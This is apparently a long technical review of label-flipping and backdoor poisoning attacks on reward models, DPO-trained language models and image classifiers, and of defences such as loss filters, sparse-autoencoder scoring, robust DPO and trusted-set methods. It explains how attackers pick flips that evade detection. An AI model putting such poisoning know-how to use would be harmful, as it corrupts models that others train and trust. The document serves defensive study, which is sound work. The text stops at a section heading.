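An attacker can flip a preference label by swapping the winner and the loser. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped about 90 labels (0.3%) in a set of 30,000 safety comparisons. The reward model then gave its highest score to a response it would otherwise have ranked last. The attack was easier because the dataset repeats many prompts and responses, so a few flips can cover most of the comparisons involving one response. When they flipped 1% of the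 labels and then trained a language model, it chose the attacker's response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without an attack. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests 22 language models and finds that larger ones aren't always harder to poison.

### Why a flipped preference looks ordinary

Checks based on neighbour votes or class centres only work if a label means the same thing for every example. Unlike "deer", the label "the first response is better" doesn't, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. A defender can instead subtract the features of the losing response from those of the winner. Flipping the label reverses the direction of this difference, so a flipped pair would stand out among similar pairs in which raters consistently preferred, say, the polite response to the rude one.

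Disagreement among raters is a harder problem. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs in which the better response scores one point higher than the other. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, honest raters will choose the worse response in about 2,690 of them. If an attacker flips 100 of the other labels, a defender with a perfect reward model will find about 2,790 labels that contradict the scores. Only 3.6% of those will be poisoned, and the defender can't use the scores to tell them apart from the honest ones.

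A small blind study gives some idea of how often raters disagree. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked three people to compare the same 120 pairs of images. In each pair, one image contained something an attacker wanted to promote, and the other lacked it and was of lower quality. One rater preferred the attacker's image in 49% of pairs, another in 70%, and the majority in 71%. These figures imply that the raters disagreed on at least 28 pairs (23%).

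For text, the accuracy of reward models gives a rougher indication. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two unpoisoned datasets. The models correctly predicted 71.8% and 72.6% of the preferences in held-out data, so a defender who relied on one of them would wrongly suspect about 28% of honest labels. These figures don't measure agreement between people, because some of the errors must be the models' own.

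### Early attempts at detection

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 discuss detecting poisoned labels, all using language models that are now old and small. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that LLaMA-7B would learn to write longer answers. They then tried deleting the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and retraining the model.

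| Training data | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers | Reward model prefers the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% | 41.5% |
| 5% flipped | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| 5% flipped, then filtered | 76.8 | 65.3% | 12.0% | 49.5% |

The filter shortened the answers but made more of them harmful. It hardly changed the reward model's preference for longer responses, which suggests that it missed most of the flipped labels, although Wang and colleagues don't report how many it removed.

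The choice of which labels to flip probably explains this. The attacker favoured pairs whose two responses had similar scores under a clean reward model. If the scores differ by 0.1, flipping the label raises the loss only from 0.64 to 0.74. An honest rater who prefers a response that scores two points lower produces a loss of 2.13, so a filter based on loss would delete that rater's label first. Filtering by loss can find some flipped labels in classification data, but here the attacker could choose pairs on which either answer was plausible.

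Wu and colleagues tested three defences on their LLaMA-7B reward model. Spectral signatures and a loss filter deleted suspicious pairs, while ALIBI, a training method, added random noise to the labels and corrected for it statistically. With 0.3% of labels flipped, none of them significantly affected the attack. Because of the computation required, they did only a single run and left out a fourth defence, Meta-Sift.

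The test also put spectral signatures at a disadvantage, because for text Wu and colleagues applied the method to input embeddings instead of the trained reward model's features.

ALIBI did better outside language models. On product comparisons derived from Amazon ratings, with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks promoting a product and about 40% for attacks demoting one. It also helped in two of three simulated robot tasks, where spectral signatures and the loss filter mostly didn't.

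*Best-of-Venom*, by Baumgärtner and colleagues, describes an attack that adds new preference pairs instead of flipping existing labels. The preferred responses in those pairs mention a target such as Coca-Cola favourably or unfavourably, and the poisoned pairs make up 1% to 5% of the data. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured the poisoned responses as very similar to genuine ones in meaning and wording, and concluded that clustering and anomaly detection would not easily filter them out. They did not run a detector, although the paper is sometimes read as evidence that detectors fail on preference data.

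Another of their measurements, which compared how often different words appear in each group of responses, weakens that conclusion. On one dataset, the difference between poisoned and genuine preferred responses was 0.319, about three times the difference between genuine preferred and rejected responses (0.108). On the other, the differences were 0.271 and 0.151. Counting phrases, as TraceGuard does for captions, might also easily find thousands of added responses that all name the same company.

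More usefully for a defender, they found that a reward model trained on clean data rarely picked the poisoned responses unless most of the language model's output already mentioned the target. They therefore recommend using different data sources for the reward model and for the language model's initial training.

Wu and colleagues also recommend limiting each person's share of the labels, as Bursztein does. The safety dataset they used comes from a collection of about 330,000 pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it.

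They also recommend asking many people about each pair and taking the majority vote. Suppose each honest rater has a 73% chance of choosing the better response. The majority of three honest raters will be right 82% of the time, but this falls to 53% if one of the three is malicious. With nine raters, one malicious vote only reduces accuracy from 93% to 86%, but the defender needs nine labels per pair.

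### Genuine preferences for altered images

More recent detection results come from BadReward, Duan and colleagues' attack on models that generate images. In the version they used to test detectors, the attacker alters the images and honest raters supply the labels. The changes are too faint for most people to notice, but they shift the features that a frozen encoder computes, so a bowl of mixed fruit might have features close to those of a strawberry. Raters prefer the altered picture because the alternative is worse, and the model learns to associate "fruit" with strawberries.

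This is clean-label poisoning, so even a check that caught every false preference would miss it. When three new raters compared 120 of the poisoned pairs, the majority agreed with the intended choice in 91.7% of them. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack made the target appear in up to 96.9% of images generated from prompts containing the trigger.

Duan and colleagues tried six detectors. Some used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the average, relative to the normal variation in each direction. Others used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. The last two used the scores of a reward model trained on clean pairs.

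| What the detector examines | Method | AUROC | Poison found at 1% false positives | Poison found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the preferred image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the preferred image | Isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
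| Score of the preferred image | Reward model | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Difference between the two scores | Reward model | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The method in the last row is the closest to a label check, because it tests whether a clean reward model agrees with the rater. At a 5% false positive rate, it found 4.5% of the poison, slightly less than random selection would, even though its AUROC was well above 0.5.

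Even the best detector would be hard to use. In a dataset of 45,000 pairs with 900 poisoned, it would flag about 214 poisoned pairs and 2,205 clean ones at the 5% setting. Its result may also be too optimistic. Duan and colleagues point out that different image generators produced the poisoned and clean images, so the detector may partly have been recognising the generator. They also gave the defender clean pairs to set the cut-offs and train the reward model.

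These numbers are weak evidence of how well a defence finds flipped preferences. Wang et al. and Wu et al. did test flips, but they reported how well the attack worked after the defence, not what share of the flips the defence found.

### Scoring pairs by safety features

A defender can look for wrong preferences more selectively by checking one quality at a time. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this for safety in *SAFER*. They train a reward model on about 102,000 preference pairs, then train a sparse autoencoder on its internal activations. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, here 64 from a dictionary of 16,384. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a refusal to help with a harmful request.

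To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues look for those that differ most between preferred and rejected responses, then ask the language model GPT-4o to rate how relevant each one is. They keep 32. Each pair then gets a score:

score = (safe − unsafe activation per token in the preferred response) − (safe − unsafe activation per token in the rejected response)

Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens, a total safe activation of 12 and a total unsafe activation of 2. Its score is (12 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.5. The rejected response has 40 tokens, a safe activation of 1 and an unsafe activation of 13, so its score is −0.3. The pair's score is the difference, 0.8. If an attacker had flipped the label, the pair's score would be −0.8, which would rank among the most suspicious. A defender can also see which features produced the score and read the responses with those features in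 mind.

Deleting the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward models slightly. The table shows accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after deleting 4% of the pairs.

| Reward model | No deletion | Random deletion | Deletion by reward difference | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.30 | 92.97 | 92.84 | 94.20 |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.86 | 94.32 | 94.46 | 96.46 |

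Random deletion changed the smaller model's accuracy by up to about one point in either direction, depending on how much was deleted, so a gain of 1.9 points is encouraging but not large. Deleting more than 4% didn't help further. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger deletions remove rare but useful borderline cases.

The filter ran on the datasets with no planted flips, so the experiment gives no recall or AUROC. SAFER also gets its features from a reward model trained on the suspect labels. If enough of those labels were poisoned, the method might choose the wrong features or treat an unsafe one as safe. It wouldn't catch flips aimed at something other than safety, such as answer length, unless the defender built a separate score for that.

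An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. Flipping the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.30 to 83.11, while its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed. Random flips at the same rate did no damage. SAFER should easily find the targeted flips if it uses a clean reward model, because the flipped pairs would have the lowest scores. But a defender with only the poisoned data would not have that model.

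### Training that tolerates flipped preferences

A defender can try to limit the damage that any set of flipped labels could do, without finding the flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) develop two versions of DPO for this purpose in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The defender has to supply only K, an upper limit on the number of flipped pairs.

Their analysis applies to log-linear models. Such a model has a fixed list of features for each response and learns one weight per feature. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its weighted total. In this kind of model, flipping a pair always changes its contribution to training by the same amount, whatever the current weights are:

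impact = β × length of (features of A − features of B)

If A's features are (0.6, 0.8), B's are (0.6, −0.8) and β is 1, the difference is (0, 1.6) and the impact is 1.6. Swapping A and B doesn't change the length of the difference, so the defender can calculate the impact before training without knowing whether the label is correct.

The first version, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the greatest impact. An attacker may have flipped other pairs, but each of those has a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average training gradient, which determines each update to the weights, can move from its value on the full clean dataset:

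shift ≤ bias from trimming + K × (largest remaining impact) ÷ (N − K)

Suppose N, the number of pairs, is 10,000, K is 1,000, the deleted pairs have an average impact of 1.6, and the largest remaining impact is 1.2. The surviving flips can shift the gradient by at most 1,000 × 1.2 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.133. Without trimming, 1,000 flips could shift it by up to 1,000 × 1.6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.16.

The bias from trimming can cancel out this improvement. Without clean labels, the defender can't calculate the bias exactly, and the paper's formula shows only that it is at most 0.28 in this example. The overall guaranteed limit is then 0.413, worse than the 0.16 without trimming. The same problem arises beyond this example because the formula for the bias always includes the full shift that the attacker could cause without trimming. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming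 reduces it. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

A second theorem gives a limit on how far the final weights can be from those learned on clean data, however long training lasts. The limit is the gradient shift divided by the curvature, a measure of how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the curvature is small, the limit is loose. The defender can increase the curvature by penalising movement away from the starting weights, but the penalty also makes the model learn less from correct labels.

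The proof requires K to be at least the true number of flips, the weights to stay within a fixed distance of their starting point, and each training step to use the whole dataset. The features must also vary in every direction that training can change. The log-linear assumption is the most restrictive, because training a real language model changes its features as well as its final weights. Yang and colleagues describe their experiments on small non-linear models as preliminary.

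The second version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives high-impact ones less weight. In the main experiments, the weights ran from about 0.09 for the pair with the greatest impact to almost 1 for the pair at the cut-off.

Those experiments used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes, with 30% of the labels flipped. Each model's score was the difference between its probabilities and those of a model trained on clean data, so lower is better. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs with the greatest impact, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, Soft-Trim-K 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. This case is the most favourable for Trim-K because Trim-K deletes every flipped pair.

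A targeted attack was harder to resist. Ordinary DPO with the penalty scored 0.1296. Adding Soft-Trim-K reduced this to 0.1232 and adding Trim-K to 0.1176, an improvement of only 9%. Trim-K also has to delete 48,000 pairs at this setting, and deleting any that the attacker didn't flip wastes good data.

Across three preference datasets, the penalised versions of both methods beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower rates, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack. This limits the methods' practical use, because Wu and colleagues needed to flip only 0.3% of labels to control a reward model, and Wang and colleagues flipped 5%.

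## Using a small set of trusted labels

A defender who verifies some labels by hand can use this trusted set to choose a check's settings, extend the correct labels to similar examples, or train a detector to separate clean data from suspect data. The benefit depends on which examples are verified and how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

### Choosing settings and thresholds

LEMoN, the caption check that adds neighbours to CLIP similarity, has several settings to tune. *LEMoN* reports that using fixed settings instead of tuned ones lowered AUROC by 1.6 points on average across 18 combinations of dataset and error type, and by 4.1 at most. Tuning on about 100 to 500 verified examples was enough to beat the fixed settings on all four caption datasets. But on the three datasets where the fixed settings did worse than CLIP similarity alone, tuning on that many examples only matched CLIP similarity,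 which needs no verified captions.

Those tests also had errors in 40% of captions, so 100 verified examples included about 40 wrong ones to learn from. With 3% poison, a defender would have to verify about 1,300 captions to find as many. Planting false captions takes less work. LEMoN searched for natural errors using settings tuned on planted ones.

Trusted examples can also set the cut-off above which a score counts as suspicious. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, do this with 30 clean references per class. Their method trains a model on the suspect data, then rebuilds each example's features as a weighted mixture of the references with the same label. It looks for a class in which many examples differ from their rebuilt versions in the same direction, and scores each example in that class by how far it lies in that direction. The references get scores too, each rebuilt from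 the others, and these determine the cut-off:

threshold = average reference score + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1 ÷ number of references)

The value of t comes from a standard statistical table, for a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the reference scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 30 references, t is 2.46 and the threshold is 2.25. With only five, t is 3.75 and the threshold rises to 3.05, so a poisoned example scoring 2.8 would not be flagged.

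On each of three image datasets, SCR detected an average of at least 99.7% of the poisoned images, with an average false positive rate of at most 2%. It removed nothing from unpoisoned data. But 30 references per class adds up to 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The method also assumes a single target class, and all twelve attacks in the tests altered the images, so its performance when only the labels are flipped is unknown.

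### Label propagation

Label propagation, which Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani described in 2002, spreads trusted labels through a graph of similar examples. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Link each example to its nearest neighbours.
2. Give each trusted truck a score of 1 and each trusted deer a score of 0. Start all the other examples at 0.5.
3. Replace each untrusted example's score with the average score of the examples linked to it.
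4. Repeat step 3 until the scores stop changing, keeping the trusted scores fixed.
5. Flag each example whose final score contradicts its assigned label.

In the invented example below, photos 1 and 5 have verified labels, and an attacker has flipped the labels of photos 3 and 4.

| Photo | Shows | Label | Linked to | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deer | deer, verified | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
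| 2 | deer | deer | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | truck | deer | 2, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | truck | deer | 3, 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 5 | truck | truck, verified | 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Photos 3 and 4 end up above 0.5, so the method flags their "deer" labels. A neighbour vote that flags a photo when more than half of its neighbours have a different label would miss both, because only one of photo 3's three neighbours has a different label and photo 4's neighbours are evenly split. The vote would flag photo 5 instead, because both of its neighbours have false labels. Label propagation avoids these errors by ignoring the suspect labels until the last step.

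But the method relies heavily on the trusted labels. If someone had wrongly verified photo 5 as a deer, every score would fall to 0 and both false labels would go undetected. A group of examples with no path to a trusted one stays at 0.5, so the method can't tell whether their labels are false.

### Spreading verdicts from known poison

*SAGE* describes a one-step relative of label propagation. It spreads the verdicts "clean" and "poisoned" instead of class labels, so it can find altered images that are correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, the defender starts with two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two known poisoned images. Every other image gets this score:

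score = sum of exp(τ × similarity) over the poisoned images ÷ the same sum over all 22 images

The constant τ comes from training the encoder. Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Its score is 16,206 ÷ 24,275, or 0.67. The method deletes the image because its score is at least 0.5.

Against three attacks meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and deleted 769 to 995 images in total. Against four clean-label backdoors, it reduced the attack success rate from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

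How evenly the clean examples were spread over the classes mattered more than how many there were. SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when given the same number of examples from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were drawn at random. The paper's main results for the same attacks imply that SAGE deleted 347 to 506 clean images with balanced classes, so the 180 to 220 figure may be too low, but even the higher range is far below the range for random draws.

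The two known poisoned images may be the hardest part to obtain, because 1% of the dataset was poisoned in these tests and inspectors miss most images poisoned this way.

### Naming clusters by hand

Instead of verifying individual labels, people can name whole clusters. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, call their version LABOR:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
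2. Cluster the same data without its labels, using as many clusters as there are classes.
3. Look at fewer than 20 random examples from each cluster and name the cluster after the majority.
4. Delete every example for which the classifier's prediction differs from the cluster's name.

The probability of naming a cluster correctly is:

probability = sum, over every k greater than n ÷ 2, of (n choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

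Here n is the number of examples inspected and p is the share of the cluster that belongs to its main class. If p is 0.8, inspecting five examples identifies the main class correctly 94% of the time, and inspecting 15 does so 99.6% of the time. At 15 examples per cluster, ten clusters require 150 inspections.

| Data and trigger | Clustering accuracy | Examples deleted | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
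|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 82.5% | 5,253 of 50,000 | 99.7% / 11.7% | 93.0% / 92.7% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, invisible pattern | 70.0% | 28,579 of 100,000 | 93.3% / 12.4% | 85.1% / 83.7% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 85.9% | 1,473 of 11,360 | 99.2% / 10.4% | 86.4% / 86.3% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 86.4% | 576 of 25,000 | 92.6% / 7.8% | 90.3% / 88.6% |

LABOR deletes a lot of clean data. Only 500 of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least 4,753 of the deletions were mistakes. The deletion count for film reviews is hard to explain. At 86.4% accuracy, about 3,400 reviews are in the wrong cluster, and a classifier that had learned its training labels well would give most of them a label that differs from their cluster's name.

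LABOR should work on flipped labels on clean photographs, since the flips can't affect the clustering, but Luo and colleagues tested it only on data with triggers. They say it doesn't work on clean-label poison, because the label matches the cluster's name.

### Training a detector

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, used 1,000 trusted images, without labels, to train a network to behave differently on clean and poisoned data. The training alternates between lowering the variance of the network's outputs across classes on a batch of trusted images and raising it on a batch of suspect images. The variance is lower when the outputs are more equal. For three classes, the outputs (2, 2, 2) have a variance of 0 and (6, 0, 0) have a variance of 8. When the suspect data has labels, the second step raises the error on those labels instead of the variance.

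Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. The second step has the larger effect on poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss. If a batch contains very little poison, the clean images dominate the second step, so ASSET first uses a smaller network to pick out the batch's most suspicious images and applies the second step only to those.

Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET found 95.8% of the poison on average with 1.5% false positives, and retraining reduced average attack success from 94.3% to 2.7%. It also worked at very low and very high poison rates, missing at most four of 25 poisoned images and at most eight of 25,000 in tests with two kinds of trigger.

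ASSET did less well in a later test. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poison when classes have unequal sizes, reports that in one comparison over ten attacks, ASSET's recall ranged from 52.9% to 93.0% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 21.3%. ASSET also depends on poisoned inputs differing from clean ones, so the version that ignores labels would have nothing to detect in an attack that changes only the labels.

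### When the trusted set contains poison

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on a supposedly clean set by adding a few poisoned examples to it.

| Defence and measure | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, poison found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, AUROC for spotting poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
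| Neural Cleanse, remaining attack success | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, remaining attack success | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, clean accuracy despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

One bad image in 100 made the frequency detector useless. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned image. MW-Net, the only one of the five designed for wrong labels, was much less sensitive. Even with 20 false labels in its trusted set, it did better than training without a defence, which gave 70.0%.

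Poisoned references can also distort thresholds. In the SCR example, one poisoned reference with a score of 6 among the 30 would raise the threshold from 2.25 to about 3.8.

Human inspection catches flipped labels fairly well but misses most altered images that have correct labels. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators to inspect 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 10% poisoned. The annotators found 91.7% of the flipped labels and about 89% of the images with both a trigger and a wrong label. They missed more than 86% of the altered images with correct labels and wrongly flagged 9.1% of clean images. The 91.7% figure comes from only three annotators inspecting one attack. If it holds more widely, inspecting 1,000 random examples, 3% of them with flipped labels, would leave two or three flipped labels among roughly 880 approved examples.

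Meta-Sift, the method in the same paper, selects a clean set automatically. It tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, since a model trained on clean data should predict poisoned labels poorly. A small network weights each example based on its loss. Meta-Sift averages these weights over several runs on randomly altered copies of the data, then keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison in any of the twelve attack settings, two of which were label flips.

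Meta-Sift's lowest weights don't reliably identify poisoned images. In the SAGE experiments, deleting the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest removed an average of at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images in any setting.

Newer methods also try to avoid manual verification. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes choosing a few examples from each class by a very strict standard, then using them to find more. This assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in every class, which may not be true of a rare class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a method that passes the data it classifies as clean to defences that normally need a trusted set. Its tests include the FLIP attack. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) rejects trusted sets because of the work involved and proposes training only on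 a selected subset of the data.

### Discarding labels but keeping the inputs

A defender can discard a suspect label without deleting the example. In Dey and Islam's dog→cat test, catching 90% of the flips with the trimmed class-centre margin meant deleting 2,082 correctly labelled photographs. Semi-supervised training could still use those photographs, and the flipped ones too:

1. Train a model on the examples whose labels the defender still trusts.
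2. Let the model predict labels for the rest.
3. Keep the predictions above a confidence threshold, such as 95%, as pseudo-labels.
4. Continue training on both groups and update the pseudo-labels as the model improves.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes a defence that splits the data into clean and polluted pools in this way and keeps updating the split during training.

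False pseudo-labels can reintroduce poisoned labels. If the check missed some flipped labels, the model may have learned to classify certain dogs as cats. It can then assign a 97% probability of "cat" to a discarded photograph of such a dog, which restores the false label. Making the first predictions with frozen features and verified labels reduces this risk.

Triggers left in the inputs are a separate danger. If an image of a truck stamped with the trigger gets the correct pseudo-label, training on it helps remove the backdoor, just as training on relabelled images does. But if the model has already learned the trigger, it will classify the truck as a deer, and training on that pseudo-label will strengthen the backdoor. With clean-label poison, even a correct pseudo-label is harmful, because an altered photograph of a deer goes back into training labelled "deer" with the trigger still in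 it.

Sabolić and colleagues retested two defences that use semi-supervised training, DBD and ASD, on clean-label attacks. The table gives attack success.

| Attack | No defence | DBD | ASD | VIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label Consistent | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| SIG | 98.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 14.7% |
| CLBA | 80.0% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 14.1% |

Both DBD and ASD left the CLBA backdoor stronger than it was without a defence. VIBE never failed completely, partly because it filters out distant images before training.

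Discarding labels can also lower accuracy. In a test against an attack on label-free training, DBD's clean accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 61.9% for a simple classifier trained with all the labels on features from the same encoder. Sabolić and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels that DBD discards. Keeping the inputs is safest when the defender has good reason to believe that the attacker could change only labels.

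### Choosing which examples to verify

Random sampling easily misses small groups. If a source supplies 1% of a dataset, 100 random examples will miss it 37% of the time. If a class has 20 examples out of 50,000, even 500 random examples will miss it 82% of the time.

A trusted set that misses a source can mislead a defender because false alarm rates vary between sources. *TraceGuard* tested its filter on an unpoisoned mixture of equal parts from CC3M and the training and validation sets of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The filter deleted 41.4% of the CC3M examples but only 5.7% of those from COCO's validation set. A defender who verified only COCO examples would have badly underestimated how much clean data was lost.

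The defender should divide the data by assigned label and source, and verify the labels of some random examples from every combination. Sampling from each cluster as well helps find rare kinds of example hidden under a common label, such as ambulances labelled "truck". About 30 examples per group is a reasonable start, but it can't rule out a small attack. If 10% of a group's labels were wrong, there would be a 4% chance that all 30 random examples were correctly labelled.

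Because this procedure overrepresents small groups, the defender has to weight the results by group size. Suppose 2 of 50 verified labels are wrong in a source of 40,000 examples, and 10 of 50 are wrong in a source of 1,000. The simple average of the two error rates is 12%, but the weighted estimate for the whole dataset is (0.04 × 40,000 + 0.20 × 1,000) ÷ 41,000, or 4.4%.

The person who labelled an example shouldn't help verify it, and verifiers should choose a label before seeing the existing one. If two verifiers disagree, the defender can leave the example out of the trusted set but should still count it when estimating the error rate. Otherwise the estimate would cover only the easy examples.

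## Deciding what to remove and judging the result

After a check has scored every label, the defender has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with the examples that score above it. Even if the check ranks the examples well, a bad decision here can lose the benefit. Researchers can judge the result by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, but a defender in practice doesn't know the trigger and has to rely on researchers' published tests.

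### Where to put the cut-off

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as a neighbour disagreement of 0.5. The defender doesn't have to guess how much poison there is, but each score needs its own threshold.

Another rule is to delete a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples. This suits comparisons between checks, because the number deleted is the same for each. Dey and Islam counted the images that neighbour disagreement flagged at 0.5 (2,981 on truck→deer and 2,728 on dog→cat), then used the trimmed class-centre margin to delete the same number. The trimmed margin's good results therefore depend on a count that came from another score, and Dey and Islam report no threshold for the trimmed margin itself.

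Deleting the same share of each class works for scores that are comparable only within a class, but clean classes then lose as large a share as poisoned ones. Deleting 20% removes four examples from a class of 20, even if every label in the class is correct.

The defender can also infer the cut from the scores. Otsu's method tries every possible cut and keeps the one with the greatest separation:

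separation = share below the cut × share above it × (difference between the two averages)²

Suppose six labels score 0, two score 0.2 and two score 0.9. A cut between 0.2 and 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.85², or 0.116. A cut between 0 and 0.2 gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.55², or 0.073. The first value is larger, so the method flags only the two labels that score 0.9.

Dey and Islam compared several rules. Each cell gives the number of images flagged, then the share of the 1,500 flips among them.

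| Rule | Score | truck→deer | dog→cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | Neighbour disagreement | 2,981 / 91.3% | 2,728 / 67.7% |
| Otsu's method | Neighbour disagreement | 5,746 / 99.1% | 5,917 / 95.7% |
| Otsu's method | Class-centre margin | 1,405 / 88.3% | 1,630 / 70.8% |
| 1,000 trusted examples, 5% false positives | Neighbour disagreement | 3,367 / 93.5% | 3,739 / 81.9% |
| 1,000 trusted examples, 5% false positives | Class-centre margin | 3,661 / 99.3% | 3,607 / 92.2% |

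When Otsu's method was applied to the class-centre margin, about 94% of the images it flagged were flips on truck→deer, and 65% on dog→cat. With neighbour disagreement, only about a quarter of the flagged images were flips. Dey and Islam didn't retrain a model at the Otsu cuts, so their effect on the backdoor is unknown. Otsu's method would also split the scores of a clean dataset into two groups and flag the upper one.

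*TraceGuard* uses the agreement between several rankings to infer how much data to delete. When the BadCLIP++ attack poisoned 20% of a dataset, this reduced attack success to 4.0%, while always deleting 5% left it at 97.6%. But the inferred cut can also fail badly. When Concept-Guided Backdoor poisoned 20%, it caught only 3.4% of the poison and left attack success at 90.4%. Deleting 20%, the true poison rate, would have reduced attack success to 0.01%. These results come from single training runs, but the differences are very large.

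### A budget spent on the wrong classes

On dog→cat, deleting 2,728 examples based on SPECTRE's scores gave a recall of 0.233 when the examples were chosen from the whole dataset and 0.805 when they were chosen only from the "cat" class. Recall differed because the scores aren't comparable between classes.

The lower figure corresponds to about 350 flips. Only 356 of the deleted images came from the "cat" class, so nearly all 356 must have been flips. SPECTRE had ranked the images in that class very well, but the deletion rule made poor use of the ranking.

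Dey and Islam found the mistake while auditing their own code. They withdrew the earlier numbers and deleted a share of each class instead. Anyone comparing detectors should first check that the same removal budget is fair to all of them.

### Why most flagged labels may be correct

Suppose a check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on a dataset of 50,000 labels. The usefulness of its list of flagged labels depends on how many labels an attacker has flipped.

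| Flipped labels | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Share of the list that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 2,425 | 36% |
| 150 | 135 | about 2,493 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0% |

The check is equally good in all three rows. Reducing the poison to a tenth barely changes the number of false alarms, because almost all the labels were already correct. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.03% for nine out of ten flagged labels in the second row to be poisoned.

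The length of the list is also a poor estimate of how much poison there is. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give the relationship:

share flagged = true share of wrong labels × recall ÷ precision

In the first row, the estimate is 0.03 × 0.90 ÷ 0.358, or 7.5%, which is two and a half times the true share of 3%. The estimate is right only if recall equals precision.

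Li and colleagues designed a check with high precision and lower recall, so its list of flagged examples tends to be too short rather than too long. It starts from a trained model and computes the gradient for each example, which is the set of changes that training on that example would make to the model's weights. It keeps only the pattern of their relative sizes. It then gives the example the label of the most similar other class and recomputes the pattern. Without needing a threshold, it flags the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fit the original class.

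On CIFAR-10 with human and random errors, the number of labels the check flagged was 54% to 96% of the number that were wrong. It flagged at most 1.0% of a clean training set. A defender could therefore treat the number of flagged labels as a rough minimum for the number of wrong ones. These tests used ordinary labelling errors, so they don't show how the check would perform against an attacker.

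### Delete, relabel, down-weight or review

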